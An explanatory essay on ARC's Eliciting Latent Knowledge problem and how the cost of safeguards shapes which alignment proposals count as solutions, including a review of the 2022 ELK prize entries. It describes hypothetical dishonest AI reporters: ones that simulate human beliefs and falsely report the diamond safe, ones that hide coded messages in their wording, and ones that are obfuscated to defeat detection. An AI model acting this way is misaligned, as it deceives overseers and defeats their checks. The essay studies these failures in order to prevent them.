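Amodei's position comes close to conceding the fourth step. He thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. He also says some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support. He acknowledges, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. Diario TI reports that he doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. He presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

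Others draw the opposite lesson from the same danger. Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver has to stop, while Amodei proposes only slowing slightly. Representative Greg Casar said publicly that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If such a ban passed and were enforced worldwide, nobody could lawfully build the unaligned benchmark, so its cost would no longer be the standard.

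A milder law could have part of the same effect. Amodei would like regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though he proposes no specific levels. Under such a rule, a developer could not undercut its domestic rivals by leaving the safeguard out, so all of them might pay for one that doubled the cost or raised it even further. Foreign competition would then limit how much the safeguard could add to the cost. If the countries with the law were a year ahead of the rest, and computation grew equally fast everywhere, the safeguard could multiply the cost by 5 before they lost their lead. A factor of 1000 would require a lead of more than four years, or an agreement that included everyone.

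The evidence at the end of 2026 supported Christiano and colleagues' view that a thousandfold overhead counts as failure, and probably supported it for a tenfold overhead too. A doubling of the training cost is harder to judge. It means a delay of about five months, which is longer than any company had accepted voluntarily but shorter than Amodei hoped a coordinated slowdown would gain.

### Strategy stealing

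The danger might still become much smaller if only some developers use the safeguard. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. A working method, however expensive, would also give regulators something to require. Both points count against the fifth step, at least if one reads "does not remove the danger" as "does no good".

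Christiano's idea of strategy stealing helps to show why cost matters to that kind of defence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. If the assumption holds, people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence by copying whatever works, without having to prevent every unaligned system.

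The condition about similar size is the one that involves cost. Suppose that careful developers own 90% of the world's computation and careless ones own 10%. Suppose also, crudely, that influence is proportional to computation after dividing the careful developers' amount by *k*. The careful developers then have 89% of the influence if *k* = 1.1, 82% if *k* = 2, about 47% if *k* = 10, and less than 1% if *k* = 1000.

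Copying also takes knowledge. In a reply under the post, Christiano says that the aligned AI's judgments about which resources are worth having should reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about this. An aligned system that could use only what its owners understood would lose to one that used everything it had learned. Strategy stealing is therefore connected to latent knowledge, because the owners need to benefit from what the system knows without spending so much to do so that they fall behind.

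Even a free safeguard might not be enough. The post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game between two players, A and B. If A wins, A gets 3 points and B gets 0. If B wins, B gets 3 and A gets 2, so A minds losing to B much less than B minds losing to A. If both lose, both get 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, but the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

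B would press the button, because the expected payoff of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 that B expects from passing. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, but gets 2 for certain by surrendering. So A surrenders and B wins everything, although the two started with the same resources and the same moves. B's advantage is that B gains nothing from A's victory and is willing to risk ruin for both.

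Similarly, people who care about avoiding an AI catastrophe may give way to a system, or to another developer, that puts less weight on avoiding one. No reduction in the cost of a reporter would change that.

In the same discussion, Christiano also worries that even if somebody works out how to align AI, many people may do something else, such as handing their resources to an unaligned system that seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, pointed out that strategy stealing is a sensible goal only if flexible influence gets people most of what they want and the assumption isn't too hard to make true. Otherwise, he suggested, it might make more sense to try to coordinate the world's governments to stop anyone from building unaligned AI.

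That would mean giving up the fourth step of the argument and most of the reason for the cost requirement. The requirement comes from a plan in which aligned AI competes successfully with unaligned AI. A low cost is necessary for that plan to work, but not sufficient. If governments could reliably stop people from building the unaligned version, a method that cost ten times as much could count as a solution.

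### Learners inside learners

Another argument for a low overhead would apply even if there were only one developer. If a predictor keeps learning while it runs, its inner models may need reporters of their own, and those inner models might in turn train still smaller ones.

Christiano and colleagues have what they call a rough hope for such cases, which is to apply their solution recursively, together with imitative generalization. Whether the bill stays manageable depends on how the overheads combine. Suppose there are *d* levels of learner, counting the outermost predictor, and that each learner spends all its computation on the one inside it. Suppose also that each reporter adds a fraction *r* to the cost of its learner, *including* any reporters already inside. The innermost learner then costs 1 + *r* times what it would have cost without a reporter, the next one out costs (1 + *r*)^2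 times as much, and the whole system costs

(1 + *r*)^*d*

times as much. With ten levels, an overhead of 10% per level multiplies the cost by 2.6. An overhead of 100% multiplies it by 1024. So a doubling, which might be tolerable for a single predictor, becomes a factor of about a thousand.

Ten levels is an invented number, and nobody has shown that predictors will nest learners so deeply. The assumption that each learner spends everything on the next is extreme as well. If it spends only a fraction *f* on the learner inside it, the multiple for a system with *n* + 1 levels is

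*M*(*n* + 1) = (1 + *r*) × (1 − *f* + *f* × *M*(*n*)),

starting from *M*(1) = 1 + *r*. For ten levels this gives:

| Share spent on the inner learner, *f* | Total multiple with *r* = 0.1 | Total multiple with *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 | 1024 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 446 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The compounding almost disappears when inner learning is a small part of the computation. It is dangerous only if most of the learners' computation goes to other learners and each reporter is also expensive.

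Overheads also compound only if each reporter's cost rises with the cost of the reporters inside it. That seems likely if training an outer reporter means running the whole predictor many times with the inner reporters switched on. If the developer could switch them off, each reporter would add a fraction *r* of the learner's original cost, and the total would be 1 + *d* × *r* times that cost, even with *f* at 100%. Ten levels would then multiply the cost by 2 for *r* = 0.1 and by 11 for *r* = 1. If a single trained reporter could work for every inner model, the inner levels might add almost nothing.

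Using the same *r* at every level introduces an error in the other direction, because extra computation that grows sublinearly is proportionally larger for the small inner learners. An extra *C*^0.9 operations adds only 0.25% for a predictor that takes 10^26 operations to train, but 10% for an inner learner that takes 10^10. A fixed addition of ten billion operations would be negligible for the large predictor's own training, but it would double the computation for the small learner every time the predictor trained one.

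## When human science costs more than gradient descent

The outcome of one round of the game between builder and breaker depends on cost. In that round, the builder proposes having AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows, so that people can label cases that would otherwise fool them.

### Teaching people what the predictor knows

The proposal repairs an earlier one, in which a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool other people who are watching, and labels the result. The operator knows what really happened, so these labels would penalize a reporter that simulates the people watching, but not one that checks for every trick a human could have thought of. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that such a reporter would miss, in which a plan corrupts a computer's memory using a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered. No human operator could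 stage that attack on purpose. An operator who hit on it by accident would probably believe the footage and label it wrongly, which would penalize the direct translator.

The builder's answer is to have people learn more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, such as reading books, weighing arguments and running experiments. Unaided people might not keep up with an AI that learns very quickly, so AI assistants would do much of the science. Developers would train them by methods such as debate and amplification, which break a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge directly. An operator who had learned about transistors from the assistants could then carry out the memory attack and label it correctly. A reporter that used only what people knew at the start would get that example wrong, so training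 would steer away from that kind of reporter.

There may be no safe way to train such assistants, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants do science and honestly describe the results as well as they can with the time and resources available. Christiano had already spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even under this assumption.

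### The breaker's reply

Gradient descent changes a predictor's parameters in whatever way lowers the loss, whether or not anyone understands the change, while people doing science make changes they understand. The two processes are so different that there is no particular reason to expect them to need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. Either could need less for a given kind of knowledge. In the breaker's case, the predictor has learned things that take much more computation to learn by science.

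Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape into which a protein folds. They find it very plausible that training a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. In that case, the best way to make progress in biology might be to train large networks to predict how living systems behave, and people might understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

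This is an appeal to intuition, with no estimate of either cost. It also shows how much the builder's strategy requires. A chemist who wants to know whether a drug will stick to a protein needs a true answer but doesn't need to know how the protein folds. The SmartVault's owner would understand the answer "the diamond is gone" without knowing anything about transistors. Assisted science produces the explanation only because people need it to stage and label the attack. If the explanation is too costly, so is this way of getting training data, but that doesn't show that an honest reporter would be too costly.

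If the budget runs out before people understand the world as well as the predictor does, training may produce a more knowledgeable human simulator. This reporter draws the best inferences it can from the predicted footage, using the best model of the world that people could have come to understand on that budget. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. Its answers are wrong when a plan depends on knowledge outside that model.

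Suppose the predictor took 10^25 operations to train, the developer may use another 10^24 on the safeguard, and assisted science would need 10^27 to teach people everything the predictor has learned. The developer's limit is then a thousandth of what assisted science would need. The table adds invented compute figures for four ways of faking the footage.

| Way of faking the footage | Computation needed before people understand it | Budget of 10^24 (*r* = 0.1) | Budget of 10^26 (*r* = 10) | Budget of 10^27 (*r* = 100) |
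|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a picture in front of the camera | none | reporter reveals it | reporter reveals it | reporter reveals it |
| Using a bug in the camera's software | 10^23 | reporter reveals it | reporter reveals it | reporter reveals it |
| Corrupting memory through the physics of transistors | 5 × 10^25 | reporter misses it | reporter reveals it | reporter reveals it |
| Using the hardest thing the predictor has learned | 10^27 | reporter misses it | reporter misses it | reporter reveals it |

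With the original budget, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe in the last two cases, although the predictor represents it as gone. With a hundred times the budget, people learn enough to stage the memory attack and train a reporter that recognises it, but learning everything the predictor knows takes a thousand times the original budget. The whole system then costs 101 times as much as the predictor alone. At fivefold growth a year, that puts the developer nearly three years behind.

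Revealing most of the attacks may not help much, because the SmartVault searches for plans that look good. Suppose 1,000 of the plans it considers fake the footage, and the reporter exposes 990 of them. The search discards those 990, but ten remain. If one of the ten produces footage that looks better than any honest plan's, the search chooses it, and the owner loses the diamond as they would have without a reporter. A weaker search might never find those ten, though, so the extra understanding could still help. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would push debate and amplification as far as possible, and that this might well catch many bad reporters.

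### How much would be enough

The breaker can repeat the objection at any budget. If the developer may use 10^27 operations, the breaker supposes that science needs 10^29. Let *γ* be the computation that science needs to catch up, divided by the computation that trained the predictor. The strategy then needs an overhead ratio *r* of at least *γ*. The breaker chooses the case after seeing the rules, and so can always choose a *γ* larger than the *r* that the cost requirement permits, whether that is 0.1 or 1000. If the limit rises with the size of the predictor, the breaker can suppose that *γ* rises faster.

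To defeat the counterexample, the developer has to be free to keep using more computation until people have learned the material. If they could eventually learn it, a finite amount is enough in each case, and a crude upper bound can be calculated. Suppose that some model people could understand contains the missing knowledge, and that its description takes *n* bits. Assistants who tried every description of that length would find it within 2^*n* attempts. For *n* = 1000, that is about 10^301 attempts, which is finite but far more than any real computer could make.

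The developer would also have to know when to stop. One test is whether people, using what they have learned, can predict the footage as well as the predictor does. But if an attack occurs in only one recording in a million, people who don't know about it could still come very close to the predictor's average score.

The breaker may also suppose that people could *never* learn the material. Then no budget is enough, so the counterexample no longer depends on the cost requirement. Whether it is still fair depends on what people can't understand. Narrow ELK requires them to understand the question, but not the mechanism behind the answer. If they can never understand the attack but know what it means for a diamond to be missing, a reporter that says the diamond is there is still wrong. If they can never understand the fact itself, the reporter may leave it out.

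Christiano and colleagues draw this line with a story about tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and the machines influence his neurons so that he says 7. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so a reporter may call it random. Then Alice asks for the capital of France. If a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts and makes him say "Paris", a reporter would be wrong to say he gave that answer because he learned it in school, and people can see this without understanding the machine.

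So there are two counterexamples. In the first, science could discover what the predictor knows but at too high a cost, and in the second, science could not discover it at all. Dropping the cost requirement would answer only the first, provided that the assistants are as honest as the builder hopes. The first is easier to believe, because it doesn't assume that some useful facts about the world are permanently beyond human understanding.

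### Who has to prove what

Christiano and colleagues head this part of their argument "gradient descent is more efficient than science", but they claim only that this could plausibly be true for some of what a predictor learns. In a footnote, they say a builder could overturn even that claim by giving a good argument that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Because the breaker's objection is about computation, the builder would also have to show that humans can learn it with a similar amount of computation. In 2021 they did not see how to make such an argument, or how to refute a breaker who simply answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some feature of the world by some method.

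The builder has a much heavier burden of proof than the breaker, because the builder has to cover everything that gradient descent might learn. But each "no" limits what the breaker can say later, since the breaker's case has to stay consistent.

The builder might ask whether people could learn about the attack by carrying out the plan and then opening the vault. A plain "no" is hard to defend, since anyone can see that a pedestal is empty, so the breaker has to add that the plan would also thwart the inspector, or that nobody can find such a plan to test until a fully trained SmartVault produces one. The builder might then ask whether the assistants could find the pattern in the recordings the predictor learned it from. The breaker can reply that the pattern consists of a vast number of weak correlations, with no shorter summary that a person could follow. These answers make the case more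 specific, and perhaps less likely, but not contradictory.

A builder might also argue more generally that, because training is only arithmetic, the assistants could repeat and check every operation in it with a fixed amount of work per operation. That would put a fixed limit on *γ*, but it would give people a copy of the predictor without an understanding of it. They still could not tell which of its variables were related to the diamond.

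The builder's prospects depend on the kind of knowledge. If a predictor differed from people mainly in having a deeper theory of physics, scientists could track how the objects of the new theory make up those of the old one. Christiano and colleagues think this would be an unusually good candidate for a case where science beats gradient descent, but they don't expect the difference to be so simple. They worry more about models that mix habits of thought with beliefs about particular things, or that capture important regularities in many correlations with no hierarchy.

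Unlike the builder, a developer works with one real predictor, for which *γ* has a definite value that could turn out to be small.

### Searching for better beliefs

If gradient descent is so good at finding models of the world, people could try using it to improve their own. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. Its purpose, according to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, is to let overseers learn or access everything a model knows. The method has three parts:

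1. Define a space of possible changes to the human Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person, with help from AI assistants, would make after adopting any given change.
3. Search the space for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.

One can write the score of a change *z*, given observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, as

score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + log *P*(*x*₁ | *z*) + … + log *P*(*x*ₙ | *z*).

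Here *P*(*z*) is how probable people consider the change, and *P*(*x* | *z*) is the probability someone would assign to an observation after adopting the change.

If people think there is about a one in a thousand chance that repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip can corrupt the part next to it, the idea starts with a penalty of about 10 points, using base-2 logarithms. If adopting it raises the probability of each of 20 strange recordings from a quarter to a half, it gains one point per recording and ends up about 10 points ahead of leaving human beliefs as they are. An explanation gains nothing just by sounding good, because the score depends on the forecasts people would make with it.

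If the search is as efficient as ordinary gradient descent, the amount of computation used to train the benchmark (10^25 operations in the earlier example) could be enough to find the knowledge that assisted science needed 10^27 operations to find. An operator who adopted the change could then stage the attacks the reporter had been missing. The change might be too large for one person to take in, so the operator would again need AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than debate or amplification, but once more they assume it works and look for what could still go wrong.

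### When the diamond drops out of the model

The breaker's next case is an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of basic things a model uses to describe the world. The builder hopes that the search will add some facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the model that predicts best may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. The search might also keep those variables but change their meaning, which is even worse if nobody notices. Someone who adopted such a model could predict the footage very well and still not know how to label anything except the footage.

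The model might also work at a higher level than human thought. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. One could translate those principles into statements about individuals, but the model would make good forecasts without that translation.

The penalty for improbable changes doesn't rule this out, because it stays the same while the benefit of better forecasts grows with the data. Suppose people think an alien model with no objects is so unlikely to be the best one that its penalty is a million points. If that model gains a thousandth of a point on each frame of video, it makes up the penalty after a billion frames, which is a little over a year of footage at 30 frames a second.

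The builder could require the search to keep familiar concepts. The resulting model might predict less accurately than the benchmark, or need more computation to match it, and a rival who accepted the alien model would have the better SmartVault. So this counterexample also depends partly on the cost requirement. With enough computation, a model built from familiar concepts might match the alien one, and people could use it without translation. But the breaker can again suppose that the computation needed would be enormous, or that no such model exists.

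Developers might need gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as the behaviour of transistors, and people could fit these into a picture of the world they still understood. Christiano and colleagues set this hope aside because, in the worst case, the most useful models are both broad and incomprehensible.

### Describing a procedure that nobody has time to run

Scientists can't find the predictor's model within the budget, and a search that does find it may return something nobody can read. Even so, Christiano and colleagues say the builder is "not necessarily" stuck, because it may be much easier to understand a model one already has than to discover it.

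The situation has been compared to living in a simulation and receiving its code from the aliens who run it, along with enough computing power to run it and a program that renders it as video. Working out the rules from the inside might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could step the simulation forward and examine it while watching themselves walk and talk on the screen. Once somebody correctly matched parts of the code to everyday things, it might be obvious that the match was right.

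Christiano and colleagues want to describe this years-long study, not carry it out. The description would have to explain how people could tell that a translation was correct, for any model the breaker might give them. Saying that they would probably know it when they saw it isn't enough. The aim is to be convinced that a team of people, or a large structure of AI assistants trained by debate or amplification, would find the right translation with enough time.

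The cost requirement applies to the reporter that a developer eventually trains, not to this procedure, which nobody has to carry out. Sorting 60 numbered cards is a simpler problem that shows why a procedure can be useful even if nobody could ever run it. One can define the sorted order as the result of going through every possible arrangement until no card is lower than the one before it. There are about 8 × 10^81 arrangements, so nobody could finish, but the procedure defines exactly what counts as a correct result. A good sorting method provably always produces that result with fewer than 300 comparisons.

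For ELK, the slow procedure would be the imagined study, and the fast one would be training a reporter with a suitable loss function. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues had neither, and having the slow procedure would not by itself provide the fast one. A team that took several years to judge one candidate translation could not judge a new one at every step of training. The loss function would have to express whatever makes the right translation recognisable, in a form that takes little compute to check.

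Christiano and colleagues admit that this effectively brings them "back to square one", because a naive search for the right reporter may again find a human simulator. Less work remains, though, because people no longer need to rediscover what the predictor knows and only have to translate the part that bears on their questions. Since better labels alone don't seem to be enough, Christiano and colleagues also looked for penalties to add to the loss function, so that training would favour the direct translator.

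## How cost was used to judge the 2022 contest proposals

Christiano and colleagues had found a counterexample to every penalty they could think of to make training prefer the direct translator, so in early 2022 ARC offered money for better ideas. It promised between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that survived all the counterexamples it had published, even if the strategy didn't solve ELK. ARC first set the deadline for the end of January and later extended it to 15 February.

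*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists $70,000 in awards for the first 30 proposals. ARC had received 197 proposals by the time its *ELK prize results* appeared in March. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 maximum. *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the entries into families and describes how each could fail.

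Computation matters in these verdicts partly because a proposal may require too much of it compared with the unaligned benchmark, which the cost requirement forbids. It also matters because training may settle on the simplest or fastest reporter that fits the data. This can rule out an honest reporter even if the developer has ample computation to run it.

### Leaving the predictor alone

In the comments under ARC's announcement, someone proposed rewarding the AI for using concepts that people share. In a simplified version, the model would score higher if people who probed its "digital brain" could easily find things they recognised, such as neurons for diamonds and robbers. The developer could then train the model hard without its concepts diverging from human ones.

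Cotra, who seems to have written the first reply, called this uncompetitive because a rival who accepted alien concepts might get better predictions. She said the idea might still work in practice if the loss was small and developers coordinated, but ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

Mark Xu explained why a more expensive reporter was less of a problem. His reply, which also appears in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, put the hoped-for cost of a reporter at about 10% of the predictor's. Because the reporter is a small addition, making it harder to train does little harm, whereas changing the predictor's own training could rule out the concepts that make it efficient. He concluded that competitiveness for ELK proposals "primarily means that you can't change the way the predictor was ...".

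Making up for a small loss of performance can take a lot more computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor's loss is proportional to *C*^-0.05, where *C* is the amount of computation. Doubling the computation would then lower the loss by about 3%. If a rule about familiar concepts raised the loss by 5%, the developer would need about 2.7 times the computation to restore the original performance, an overhead ratio of about 1.7.

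Xu may have had larger gaps in mind. In another discussion, about redirecting a trained AI towards a new goal, he wrote that he imagined gaps less like "10x worse" and more like one side having only support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, while the other had stochastic gradient descent. He seems to mean a gap that a bigger budget wouldn't close.

His rule is stricter than the formal problem statement, which lets a developer train the whole modified system from scratch if its cost and performance stay similar. So changing the predictor doesn't automatically violate the cost requirement. But a builder who changes the predictor, rather than leaving it alone, faces the difficulty of proving that the change will add little cost for any predictor the breaker might describe, including one whose most efficient concepts are all alien. According to a third reply in the exchange,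 the builder would have to show that for every alien model, there is a comprehensible one with similar complexity and the same behaviour.

The third reply also raised an objection unrelated to cost. If a developer rewards a model for having interesting neurons, the model may develop neurons that look interesting but play no part in its predictions.

### Making the model predict through language

One prize-winning proposal, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, changes the predictor a great deal. It splits the model in two and lets only questions and answers in natural language pass between the parts. The first part, the reporter, works out what is happening and answers questions. The second part has to predict the rest of the footage from those answers, so it learns by trial and error what to ask. Both parts are trained to make the predicted footage accurate. The reporter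 also trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its answers close to ordinary language.

A human simulator would work poorly in this arrangement. If the vault is about to corrupt the camera's memory and the reporter describes only what a human would believe, the second part may fail to predict footage that depends on the corruption. The direct translator passes on more of the model's latent knowledge, which should lead to better predictions.

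Krakovna, Varma and Kumar list a loss of competitiveness as a counterexample to their proposal. They think the loss may be small if a high-level summary is enough to predict well, for example whether the diamond is in the room.

That seems optimistic for video. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most about a million situations, which may be enough to show whether a diamond appears in the picture but not how the light falls on it. The benchmark has no such limit on what one part can pass to another. Because the model must go through the questions for every prediction, its performance could suffer even when no human asks anything. The questions also add running time. If each added 5%, twenty would double it.

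Allowing longer answers would improve performance, but it would also let the reporter hide information in its choice of words. The second part could even ask what the input was and do all the work itself. To counter this, the proposal penalizes answers that are long, unpredictable or unlike what a person would write. Penalizing length, however, further reduces competitiveness, according to the proposal.

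When the Alignment Research Center explained how this family of proposals could fail, it cited the hidden information but not the cost. The most common version trains a second AI to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. This doesn't change the predictor's training, so Xu's objection doesn't apply. But the reporter can still send the second AI a coded message through its phrasing or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle.

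Entries that failed against these simple codes received only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the codes by stripping out variations in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat those entries, the breaker had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide a message in a consistent and believable description of the world, for instance in what it says about the dark side of the moon. ARC gave these entries prizes because it wasn't sure that any reporter could do this with a realistic amount of computation.

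Another proposal tried to reward the predictor's honesty with savings in computation. The predictor may hand some of its work to a separate helper AI that reasons as a human would, but only by describing the situation in human terms. A human simulator saves no computation this way, because it has already done the human's reasoning, but an honest predictor might. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes an invented room with a computer in the corner, running whatever calculation the predictor needs. If the result seems important to what happens next, the helper will do the calculation. This saves the predictor more computation than an honest description would, and the invented description has almost nothing to do with the vault.

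### A dataset that nobody has to pay for twice

Another commenter under the announcement defended an expensive method because most of the expense would occur only once. The developer would train a model to predict what people would answer, given how much information they had and how well they could reason. People differ in both respects, and narrow programs that beat humans at particular tasks would extend the range. The developer could also show the model the view from one camera while the people checking its predictions saw several. The developer would then ask the model what someone with the predictor's own information and ability would answer, hoping that the answer would be true.

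Most of the additional cost would be the one-time cost of making the dataset, which later users wouldn't have to pay again. The commenter claimed only that this might slightly ease the competitiveness problem, compared with methods that change how the predictor learns.

If one dataset is enough, its expense is fixed, so the overhead ratio falls as predictors grow, and developers could share the expense. But each new predictor would have to process the examples again and would need its own reporter, even if the questions and labels stayed the same, because a reporter reads the internal state of a particular predictor.

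The larger problem is that the dataset may stop being good enough. The reply to the commenter compared this to the objection to assisted science: if the predictor knows something that none of these tricks would reveal, no example in the dataset can distinguish an honest reporter from a well-informed human simulator. So with a fixed dataset, the cost requirement becomes easier to meet as predictors grow, but the reporter may no longer be honest.

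A one-time expense can meet the limit at every scale only if the same dataset works at every scale, and in the breaker's case it doesn't. Developers could extend the dataset for each new generation, but its cost would then recur, and the overhead ratio would fall only if that cost grew more slowly than the predictor's.

### Scrambled human simulators

A human simulator has to contain something like a model of how people reason, so several entrants proposed penalizing any reporter that was useful for predicting people. For example, one could train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, or measure how much one has to alter the reporter before it predicts people well. To distinguish a human simulator from a good reporter, the test would cover behaviour that the reporter's training data leaves out, such as the answers people give when they are unsure.

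The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that training could produce a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand or adapt. Many researchers think that a powerful form of it, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. A reporter obfuscated in that way could be run, but essentially nothing else could be done with it. ARC thinks that simpler obfuscation would defeat each of the concrete proposals.

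The reply depends on two comparisons. Let *h* be the cost of a plain human simulator, *s* the added cost of scrambling it, and *d* the cost of the direct translator. Let *u* be the cost of unscrambling the simulator, and *p* the cost of learning to predict people from scratch. ARC's counterexample needs:

- *h* + *s* < *d*, so that the scrambled simulator is still cheaper than the direct translator;
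- *u* > *p*, so that having the scrambled simulator doesn't make it any easier to predict people.

With the invented values *h* = 1, *s* = 9, *d* = 1000, *p* = 100 and *u* = 10,000, the test can't tell the two reporters apart at any budget. With a budget of 50, it can't learn to predict people from either reporter. With a budget of 200, it succeeds with both, because it can ignore the reporter and learn about people from scratch. A budget of 10,000 is enough to unscramble the simulator, but by then that is unnecessary.

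Having far more computation would therefore not help a developer, so this counterexample doesn't depend on the cost requirement. It depends on the gap between *h* and *d*, which the breaker can make as large as necessary under ARC's contest terms. If scrambling made a simulator need a million times as much computation, the breaker could suppose that direct translation needed a billion times as much.

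The penalty favors scrambling the simulator during training. This weakens the objection a builder might raise that gradient descent is unlikely to find a scrambled program, though the objection may hold for ordinary training. ARC had also warned entrants that the breaker would often describe a model that does exactly what the loss function rewards.

Two entrants wanted to penalize a reporter if someone could easily *convert* it into one that works with many predictors. This version fails for the same reason, since converting a scrambled simulator would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

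### Which proposals failed on cost

In the published results, competitiveness is ARC's basic objection to only one family of proposals, those that train the AI in simulated worlds. Developers know the truth in a simulation, so they can label every example correctly. But ARC doubts that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, so a predictor trained on them would probably perform worse than one trained on the real world. Training on both might restore performance, but a reporter that is honest in simulation may not stay honest outside it. Better AI could eventually learn to produce the simulations, but developers would then have to elicit that AI's latent knowledge.

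The table compares this family with the others. ARC does not directly answer the question in the last column, but its counterexamples suggest the answers shown.

| Proposal | How it may fail | Would a larger budget help? |
|---|---|---|
| Train in simulated worlds | The predictor is worse, or honesty doesn't carry over to the real world | Perhaps, if it paid for good enough simulations |
| Reward the predictor for familiar concepts | The predictor is worse, or its familiar concepts are only for show | Only with the worse predictions |
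| Make the model predict through language | The predictor is worse, or the answers contain hidden messages | Only with the worse predictions |
| Use AI assistants to improve the labels | The reporter imitates people who have assistants | Perhaps, if those people could eventually learn everything relevant |
| Train on a series of better and better human judges | The reporter imitates a later judge who can still be fooled | No |
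| Penalize reporters that help to predict people | Training produces a scrambled human simulator | No |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A tiny change in the predictor's state may mean a large change in the world | No |
| Let the reporter see less of the predictor | Working out what people will believe may take less information than working out the truth | No |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compressed version may keep only what a human would conclude | No |
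| Alter the predictor's state and check whether the new answers make sense | The reporter may read the alteration as a coded instruction | No |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger and stronger predictors | A predictor may start to use a new method that is easier to pair with a human simulator | No |

For compression, allowing more computation might make things worse. The dishonest method works out which worlds a human would consider possible and finds the shortest code for them. The simplest way to do this is to list every possible world, which may take too much computation to be feasible. ARC counted the existence of a shortcut that needs little computation as a further pessimistic assumption, and compression was among the ideas that won prizes.

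One reader of the announcement asked for an example of a strategy that would solve ELK but fail only because it gave up too much capability. A respondent suggested training a model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen. People could still improve those predictions through science and debate, but the model would not do better than such methods allow. The respondent knew of no solution that kept superhuman ability and was merely very expensive, and guessed that anyone who found one would be most of the way to solving the problem.

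## Whether an honest reporter can be cheap in the hardest cases

Some remarks in the ELK report suggest that an honest reporter would take a lot of resources to train, even if somebody knew how to do it. In an appendix on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, Christiano and colleagues say that ELK is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internal state. In the worst cases, the rule for identifying the concept is "more complex than the original predictor". In another appendix, they expect such a reporter to need a lot of data. Yet the cost requirement allows the reporter to add only a little to the resources the predictor needs, so the developer would have to train the more complicated of two models with far fewer resources than the simpler one.

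A complicated rule needs a lot of data because it can fit patterns that aren't there. A reporter defined by a million yes-or-no choices might match up to a million yes-or-no labels by chance, whatever the predictor's state contains. Christiano and colleagues warn that in these cases a reporter can easily "make up" the structure its evaluators are looking for. Networks can often learn from less data if they build on the parameters of a related network, but that is risky here. The predictor has to model people to predict them, and a reporter that shared the predictor's parameters could use this model to become a human simulator.

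### Length, running time and training cost

"Complex" in that remark refers to length, the number of parameters or bits it takes to write a model down. The cost requirement limits the computation for training and running a model, which is a different matter. Each of these quantities can be large while another is small:

| Example | Length | Work per use | Work to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone directory with a billion names | tens of billions of characters | about 30 comparisons | copying and sorting the entries once |
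| Rules of a simple simulated world with 10^12 cells | a few hundred bits | 10^12 cell updates per step | watching a small patch for a while |
| Encryption key | 128 bits | a fraction of a second | about 10^38 guesses |

Christiano and colleagues work through such a case using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The predictor has learned these rules. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stand still.

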